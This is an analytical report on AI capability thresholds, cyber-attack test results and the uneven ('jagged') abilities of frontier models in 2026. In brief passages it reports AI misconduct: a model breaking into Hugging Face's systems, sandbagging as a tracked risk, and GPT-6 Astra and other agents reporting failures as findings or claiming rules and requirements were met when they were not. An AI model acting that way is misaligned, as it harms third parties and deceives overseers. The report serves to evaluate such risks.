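Chance is unlikely to explain the result, even with only 11 runs. A model with a true success rate below 76% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11. If Sol had 12 attempts, the same reasoning puts its true rate below about 22%. On Epoch AI's curve, rising from 22% to 76% in 4 points requires a slope of about 0.6, nearly three times as steep as ARC-AGI's.

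The test conditions limit what the result means for real companies. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9 concludes that the result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

The conditions matter less for a comparison if both models faced them. The institute's paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), confirms that all three models worked on the same network with their safeguards off, which rules out safeguard refusals as the reason Sol failed. It is less clear whether Sol also had the head start. If it did, the gap between the models is real, because the error made the network easier for all of them. Otherwise, the error may explain some of the gap, and there is no way to tell how much.

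The scoring also exaggerates the difference, because a run counts only if the model completes every step. In the AI Security Institute's tests on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had ever done. The lead is much smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, with Mythos at 22 of 32 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 16. The number of complete attacks is still the better measure of danger, since an attacker who gets halfway may achieve nothing.

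Other tests of the two models help us judge whether Zero Energy is a fluke. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests run by the security company Irregular. The table compares some of those results with Artificial Analysis's test of routine business tasks. The last column shows how much better Astra's odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) are than Sol's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
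|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks (AutomationBench-AA) | 60% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber), easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Complete attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

Based on the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a 4-point gain on Epoch AI's index should multiply the odds by 1.4 to 2.3. The increase on the business test is within that range and the increases on the cyber tests are all above it, so Astra seems to have improved more at cyber attack than its overall score would lead us to expect.

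By late October, however, *The Epoch Brief* gave Astra an index score of 169 instead of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If Sol's score did not move, the step between the two models is 7 points, which could multiply the odds by as much as 4.4. Only the results on the easy FrontierCyber tasks and Zero Energy would then clearly depart from what the index predicts. Zero Energy is also a natural example to pick because its jump was so big, and among enough tests there will always be one that a new model has just learned to pass.

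Even the improvement in cyber attack was uneven. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "elite" tasks, and Irregular found no gain in evasion, the ability to avoid detection. The evasion result matters for Zero Energy because a network without defenders doesn't test that skill.

The comparison is good evidence that a small rise on a general index can come with a jump from never completing a dangerous task to nearly always completing it. It is weaker evidence that cyber ability has diverged from general ability, and it provides little evidence about attacks on companies with active defenders. The first finding may be enough for a safety decision. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so Astra's Critical rating triggered safeguards during development. A rise from 162 to 166 on the general index would not have triggered them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test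 in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Dangers that nobody listed

An obvious objection is that thresholds protect only against dangers that someone thought of. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. During the sixteen months in between, a model could have become extremely manipulative without crossing any of the company's thresholds.

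OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Requiring the risk to be measurable could exclude real dangers that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate group of "research categories" for risks it understands less well. In this group, The Decoder lists autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging is a particular problem for this approach because a model that hid its abilities could stay below every other threshold.

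Thresholds also measure a model's abilities rather than its tendencies. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was not Astra, which OpenAI thought might be Critical. A cyber rating can show that a model is able to break into a company, but other tests are needed to find out whether it would do so without being asked.

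A broad measure is more useful for dangers that no one has anticipated. The EU's compute threshold applies whatever the danger turns out to be, and under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to look for risks beyond the four it names. Neither rule is enough to reveal an unknown danger, but they make someone responsible for looking for one.

### Harm that takes several abilities

Another objection is that serious harm rarely depends on one skill. Irregular's complete attack scenarios require a model to plan, adapt and recover from its mistakes. A regulator who tested only for technical knowledge could miss a model that became dangerous by getting better at planning.

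This objection works well against thresholds on narrow skills, but less well against thresholds on whole tasks. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers both planning an attack and carrying it out, so a model must have every ability those steps require to reach it. A test of one skill may not show whether a model has them all. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. An official would not have guessed from those scores alone that Sol would never get through Zero Energy and Astra always would.

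Whole-task tests are much harder to run in biology than in cybersecurity. Researchers can build a fake company network and let a model attack it, but they can't let a model try to start an epidemic. They have to test parts of the process and judge how the parts fit together, so a biological threshold probably involves more guesswork than a cyber one. A rise in a system's weakest abilities is also a more useful warning sign in biology.

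### Whether general ability predicts dangerous ability

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the general score may already contain most of the information about dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute increasingly sees cyber ability as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If that is right, a model that improves overall will usually become more dangerous too, whether or not its developer intended that.

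Epoch AI's cyber index, which uses only cybersecurity benchmarks, supports this:

| Model | Overall index | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 171 |

Each model's overall and cyber scores are within about 3 points of each other. Some of this agreement may come from the method, because Epoch AI puts its field scores on the scale of the general index. The overall scores for the two older models also come from an earlier version of the data, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some cyber scores are based on only a few tests. Still, ranking these models by overall score alone would have put them in the right order for cyber ability.

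Open-weight models fit the same pattern, since they trail the leading closed models by almost the same amount in cyber capability as they do overall. The best open-weight model in October 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber index. That puts it between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, or six to seven months behind. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June with an overall score of 152, just below that of Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, which makes the general lag about seven months.

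General ability therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive. It is a much poorer guide to whether a particular model already has that ability, because an error of 3 or 4 points can be as large as the gap between Sol and Astra. One sensible approach would be to use the general score to decide when to test, and the test results to decide on safeguards. This approach would still miss dangerous narrow systems that score low overall.

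The timing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. The "safeguards off" condition in the Zero Energy test is therefore closer to how attackers would use such a model. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model could match Astra's cyber ability by about March or April 2027, though this is only an extrapolation. The AI Security Institute had measured a narrower gap against closed models up to February 2026, but cautioned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

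## How uneven the strongest systems are in late 2026

AI systems are often described as jagged because they can win medals at mathematics olympiads but get lost in a simple job with many steps. Whether officials need more than one number to describe a system's capabilities depends partly on how far this is still true. The systems have changed so quickly that the date of a test matters nearly as much as the score.

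### Peaks in mathematics

Olympiad medals now understate what the strongest AI systems can do in mathematics at their best. Olympiad problems are meant for school students, and the examiners already know the answers. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is far beyond that level. So is the computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents (models that use tools to work through many steps by themselves) found the solution in 88 hours.

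A department that buys access to a model doesn't get 10,000 agents, so comparing these proofs with one model's quick answer to an easy question would exaggerate how uneven any single product is. Public models' scores are a fairer comparison, and they are also very high. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of that benchmark. That is so close to full marks that the test can no longer measure how good the strongest models are at mathematics. Cyber attack is another strong area, as Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network showed.

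### Simple questions

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The prompts come in 136 families of four, and the prompts in a family are close variants of one another. This allows several measures of success:

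- Pass@1 is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single try.
- Pass@4 is more lenient, and counts a prompt if at least one of four tries is right.
- Pass^4 is stricter, and counts a prompt only if all four tries are right.
- Family pass@4 and family pass^4 apply the lenient and strict rules to whole families. To pass the strict version, a model has to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants.

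The Family Reliability Gap is the difference between the two family measures. It separates questions a model can't answer from questions it can answer but sometimes gets wrong.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, so they could do every family at least some of the time. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, so even the best models were inconsistent on about one family in seven.

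With four tries at each of four prompts, a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better, which suggests that their errors are concentrated in a minority of families. This is moderately good news for users, who can learn to avoid a weak spot but not a random error.

Kelly and colleagues also tested "fast-tier" models, the quicker and cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones, and these did far worse. The lowest family pass^4 score was 18.6%, and the widest gap between the lenient and strict measures was 80.1 points. These models could sometimes answer nearly every kind of question, but answered few kinds consistently.

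Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misses a detail when it first processes a picture can't recover it by reasoning longer. The models had no outside tools in the test, so a product that can crop and enlarge pictures might do better.

### How the prompts were chosen

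Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed prompt. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, made at least one error in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that it needed no special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd.

This makes sense for a test of weak spots, because a question that every model always gets right doesn't help find them. But it means that 85.8% is not a success rate for easy questions in general. Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions, and 200 of them are each answered wrong by at least one model. On a test made only from those 200, a leading model might be unreliable on 14%, or 28 questions. If it is reliable on all the others, it is unreliable on 0.28% of easy questions. An official who took 85.8% to mean that AI fails one simple task in seven could therefore overstate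 the failure rate by a factor of fifty.

The filter also has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Five models with four tries each make twenty attempts at a question. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being right, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is wrong, so some questions probably got in by chance. Models will usually get those right later. Models that weren't on the panel may have a further advantage, because the filter selected questions that the panel's models found hard.

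The 73% figure needs similar care, because if models fail more often on pictures, the filter selects more pictures, which then make up more of the errors. The figure is good evidence of where models are still weak, but not of how well they interpret pictures in general.

The gap between the lenient and strict measures is the most useful result, because both come from the same filtered prompts. It shows that a model's best performance on an easy question can be a poor guide to its reliability. The gap doesn't by itself show how uneven the models are, since people also make mistakes when they answer sixteen easy questions, and a fair comparison would score them by the same strict rule.

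At least one famous weakness has disappeared. Leading models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the spring of 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI. People who still cite those puzzles as evidence that AI lacks common sense are describing older models.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark. A lot of paid work has no automatic marking scheme, and Epoch AI has tried to test models on such work by giving them its own staff's tasks.

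In a small first attempt in February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks, and they failed all of them. The most tedious was moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website, which takes a person about two hours. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that one agent had trouble copying and pasting, and another moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

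By October, Epoch AI had a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart describe. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

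Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected each of these pieces of work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model has done 65% of the job. The models also tended to earn the easier marks. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, which is why this kind of failure is hard to spot.

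Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

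The 17-point gap is some of the best evidence that a general index can miss differences that matter to an employer. I would not rely on the exact number, though.

This comparison rests on a few hand-graded tasks from one research organisation, and other tasks could change the gap or even the order. The investment research firm SemiAnalysis has its own benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on that benchmark but calls it bad at software engineering.

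Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes total failure more likely. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Long professional projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. In most cases, a program checks the finished file, model or spreadsheet against the expert's version.

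The best result came from GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Its scores in the three tiers of difficulty were:

| Tier | Tasks | Average score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The average score gives credit for partial success, so it is always higher than the completion rate. No combination of model and software completed more than one in 38 tasks (2.6%) in the hardest tier. However, that tier consists of the hardest projects in the collection, so the near-zero results are partly due to how the tasks were selected. The models are also from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

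The differences between fields are more informative. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored similarly across fields, averaging roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. A ranking of models can't show this shared weakness.

The projects were not simple, since they took experts a long time too. But the same combination of GPT-5.5 and Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, so a score on short technical tasks may be a poor guide to how well a system does professional work.

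The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, is at least as good as a paid professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. On *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% in their best configurations. So even among tests of long professional work, a model can score much higher than another on one test and about the same on a different one.

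### Routine office work

The usual picture of uneven AI concerns jobs that are long but not intellectually hard, and office work fits that description better than architecture does. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. An agent must complete a nine-hour workday, handling routine requests while running a project that needs help from other departments. New events keep changing its priorities. It passes only if it meets every responsibility and never does anything prohibited.

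Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than one in five. With only 56 workdays, the margin of error on Fable's score is about 12 points either way, so its lead over Gemini could be partly luck. The gap between these two and most of the other models is too large to be due to luck.

It is hard to judge whether 69.6% is good without scores for people under the same rule. An employee who made a serious mistake on three days out of ten would soon lose the job. But a day also counts as failed if the agent misses a single duty, and many competent people would miss something on a busy day. The result shows that the best agents still need supervision, but not that they are worse than an average clerk.

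Other tests suggest that the difficulty is in meeting every requirement at once. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tested agents on routine work in areas such as insurance and medical billing, with rulebooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of thirty configurations passed 36.2% of the trials. Some agents forgot details of the rules during long runs. Others ran a required check and then acted against its result, or reported that they had followed a rule when they hadn't.

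The 65 tasks have 824 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 13 each. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would pass roughly a third of the tasks. An agent that passed 36.2% of the tasks could therefore have met most of the individual criteria.

The gap between partial and complete success is even wider in programming for an organisation. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), agents have to find out what to build by asking 26 simulated colleagues and reading workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of their code but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When GPT-6 Astra and another model received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points but they completed no more assignments, so poor communication was not the only problem.

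Agents also do worse in messy surroundings, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), their pass rate fell from 76.7% in an environment that an expert had prepared for the task to 68.0% when they had to find the relevant materials among all of an employee's materials.

### Task length and small errors

METR, an AI evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of its tasks are in software. In February 2026, Epoch AI expected the best models to reach a time horizon of about one day by the end of the year.

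The horizon varies widely by type of work. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to eight minutes on these tasks. The ratio may well be out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. But the 40 minutes is the model's time, while METR counts the time a person would need, so the two can't be compared directly.

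A horizon of one day also doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work reliably. Suppose the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute, and a model has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/8). The task can be no longer than about two and a half hours for an 80% chance of success, and about seven minutes for 99%.

The same arithmetic works with steps instead of minutes. With 99% success at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of getting through without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. People often use this calculation to explain why AI fails at long tasks, but the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

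| Assumption | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% success per step, independent errors, no corrections | 37% |
| The same, but the system catches and fixes half its errors | 61% |
| The same, but it catches and fixes nine in ten | 90% |
| No errors in half the jobs, 98% success per step in the other half | 57% |
| 99% success per step for the first 50 steps, 97% for the last 50 | 13% |

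Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster in certain jobs, as they seem to in certain families of prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. At the same average error rate, clustering makes a perfect run more likely, because more of the errors fall in jobs that would have failed anyway. But errors can also become more common as a job goes on, for example when an agent forgets the rules it read at the start. A success rate measured on short tasks would then be too high for long ones.

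Some failures have little to do with the number of steps. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, mostly because it lacked specialist knowledge. Making each step more reliable wouldn't help much when the plan was wrong from the start.

Being able to correct errors probably matters most. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncaught error, the proof would have about 17 errors. It has none because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the author or the model can then try again. In some games, a player can recover from a mistake without undoing it. A run of the strategy game Slay the Spire takes hundreds of decisions, but one bad decision usually doesn't lose the run. Mantell and Stewart report that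 the best models win over 90% of runs at the base difficulty.

Office work has no such checker, so agents have to notice their own mistakes, and they often don't. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements agents reported as completed failed their tests. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI went wrong in the same way. This may explain how AI can produce a flawless 17-million-line proof and still leave out part of a much shorter assignment.

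### How much of the stock picture is still true

The first half of the description is still true, but it understates what the best systems can do, since they have gone from solving competition problems to proving famous conjectures.

The second half is partly out of date. The strongest models now fail short, simple text questions so rarely that researchers have to search for failures. Length alone doesn't predict failure well either, since the best agent gets through most of its simulated workdays and some of AI's greatest successes are very long pieces of work.

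Ethan Mollick, who helped to introduce the word "jagged", reached a similar view after trying Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, which he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model identified neither problem until he pointed it out.

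This is one professor's experience with a few projects, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that models do better at clearly defined tasks than at those that need judgement. Mollick's claim is slightly too strong for pictures, where *Humanity's First Exam* still finds simple errors in the best models.

The best systems are still unreliable when a job has many requirements that must all be met and no automatic check. They also have trouble with visual details and with judging the quality of their own work. These weaknesses are narrower than "AI fails at simple long tasks" suggests. They are also harder for an official to see than a wrong sum, because the result often looks finished.

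The old picture also fits cheaper models much better than the best ones. Most of the models in ORGWorld failed more than four workdays out of five, and the weakest model in *Humanity's First Exam* was consistent on fewer than one family in five. A public office on a tight budget may well buy one of these models, even if its officials read about the systems that prove theorems.

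## Whether the unevenness is shrinking

If AI systems' weak abilities are catching up with their strong ones, a single level will become safer to use with every new model, because a rating of 4 accurately describes a system that would get a 4 in everything. If the strong abilities are pulling further ahead, the same rating will hide more each year. Rules usually stay in force much longer than models stay on sale, so an official who chooses a format now is also guessing which way the trend will go.

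We can't tell from progress alone whether the unevenness is shrinking. Suppose a system scores 60 in mathematics and 20 in running a project. Its successor would have a higher average with any of these pairs of scores: 90 and 50, which leaves the gap unchanged; 90 and 30, which widens it; or 70 and 60, which nearly closes it.

### Why some abilities improve faster than others

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave four reasons to expect the unevenness to last.

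One reason is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Recent gains in mathematics and programming owe a lot to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the right answers. This works well when marking is fast and reliable, as it is for code that can be run against tests. Nobody can mark a business strategy that way, because it may take years to find out whether it worked. One of Toner's examples is planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, their reviews and where the child's friends are going. This doesn't take great intellect, but the resulting plan is hard to score.

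Another reason is that it's easier to give a model the context for some jobs than for others. A programmer can paste in a whole codebase. But one of Toner's colleagues, who manages research grants, has to know how to use several awkward web portals, which guidance documents are out of date, and who to call when something goes wrong. Much of this isn't written down.

Some settings are also adversarial, such as customer service or the military, where people try to trick the AI system, whereas a scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. Other work is physical, including parts of jobs that look like desk work. An event planner may need to walk through the venue, and a senior chemist who gives advice by video call draws on decades of handling equipment.

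The problems of checking and context affect testing as well as training. A benchmark needs answers that someone can grade and questions that fit in a file, so the abilities that are hardest to train also tend to be hardest to test. A profile built from benchmarks will therefore probably look more even than the system is.

Toner gives reasons for delays, not permanent limits. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and may be very disruptive soon. But she argues that the order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal, and that people who extrapolate straight to the end point overlook it.

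### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Unevenness can arise even when a model learns only one skill. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a kind of sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

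The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards, which it can't have memorised because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model was confident in these errors, giving its first bad moves a probability of over 97%.

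The cause was the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would include an average of about 0.33 such boards. Every training solution ended with a position one move from solved, so the training data contained a million examples of such positions, but almost certainly none as the starting board.

This model would score nearly perfectly on a benchmark of random boards, and anyone who knows how people learn would assume it could manage the easy boards too. The demonstration proves that this mechanism can produce a jagged profile. But commercial models learn from far more varied data and go through several kinds of training, so it is unclear how many of the failures of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cause.

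### Can developers train the gaps away?

Bhatia's model would probably improve quickly if its training included enough easy boards. Developers can address weaknesses one by one this way, and they have a good record of doing so. Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, for example, has been rapid.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives a reason to think that AI could also catch up with people in taste and judgement. AI has steadily matched or overtaken people at several skills that helped our ancestors survive, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking. Yet a common explanation of jaggedness, as in Moravec's paradox, is that AI struggles with skills that evolution refined in people. If a scientist's intuition about promising ideas is another evolved skill, there is no obvious reason why AI could not match it too.

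To repair a weakness, a developer has to know about it and be able to measure improvement. Both are easy for a sliding puzzle and hard for choosing a research question. Repairs also make the measured profile look more even than it is, because developers probably first fix the weaknesses that testers have published.

A more ambitious argument is that AI will soon do AI research, and will then find and repair its own gaps. The most prominent forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually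 all tasks. All the forecasters expect the first milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that the second will come before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By their summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance.

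This is a serious forecast from people who have changed their minds in public, but outsiders can't check its main input. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret much of it. One of the forecasters' simpler methods extends the recent trend in "research taste" in a straight line, which gives a date of July or September 2027. This method assumes steady progress in an ability that sceptics expect to lag because it is hard to check.

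Even if the forecast is right, unevenness could grow before it disappears. The two milestones are separate because a system could become the best AI researcher while still being worse than human experts at many other jobs. During that period, its strongest abilities would be better than ever, while its weakest might have barely improved. Toner says that people who expect automated research to close the gaps may be right, but is mostly concerned with such periods.

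### Reports from late 2026

Ethan Mollick calls the current stage "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI here as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and he thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a tiny light-up keyboard, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students.

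He stopped the experiment before the business could take anyone's money because he doubted that it would deliver something of quality. When Fable rebuilt the literature course, it also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. He thinks the remaining gaps are in taste and judgement, where it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model is weak or the instruction was vague.

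If AI systems now fail at interpreting poems rather than counting letters, their weakest abilities have presumably improved. Their abilities aren't necessarily more even, though, because the strongest have advanced too, from the olympiad medals Toner mentioned in her talk to the Riemann hypothesis.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. One round of tests can show a gap, but only repeated tests can show whether it is growing. The researchers plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models.

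METR's November update has the same limitation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

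Some evidence on the trend comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they are still uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real use with the length that benchmark trends predict. The predicted length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trends predicted.

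This is the most direct evidence of a widening gap, but it has two weaknesses. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from general index scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and will probably delegate vaguer and harder ones as agents improve. That would hold down the success rate even if the agents were getting better at every kind of task.

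### The same tests on six models

A better way to measure the trend is to give successive models the same set of tests. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, did this with nine tests based on those psychologists use for IQ, and six of Google's Gemini models. The table has six of the nine tests and three of the models:

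| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Equivalent algebra puzzles in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |
| **Gap between best and worst of all nine** | **67 points** | **38 points** | **20 points** |

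The gap shrank a great deal, which agrees with the fall in Google DeepMind's jaggedness index between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues nevertheless emphasise how unevenly the models developed, and suspect that their basic design limits their visual reasoning. The results only partly support this. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 points lower on the algebra puzzles when they were presented as pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 puzzles in both forms, so whatever caused the earlier gap wasn't a permanent limit. Performance on the other two visual tests, however, is still the weakest of the nine.

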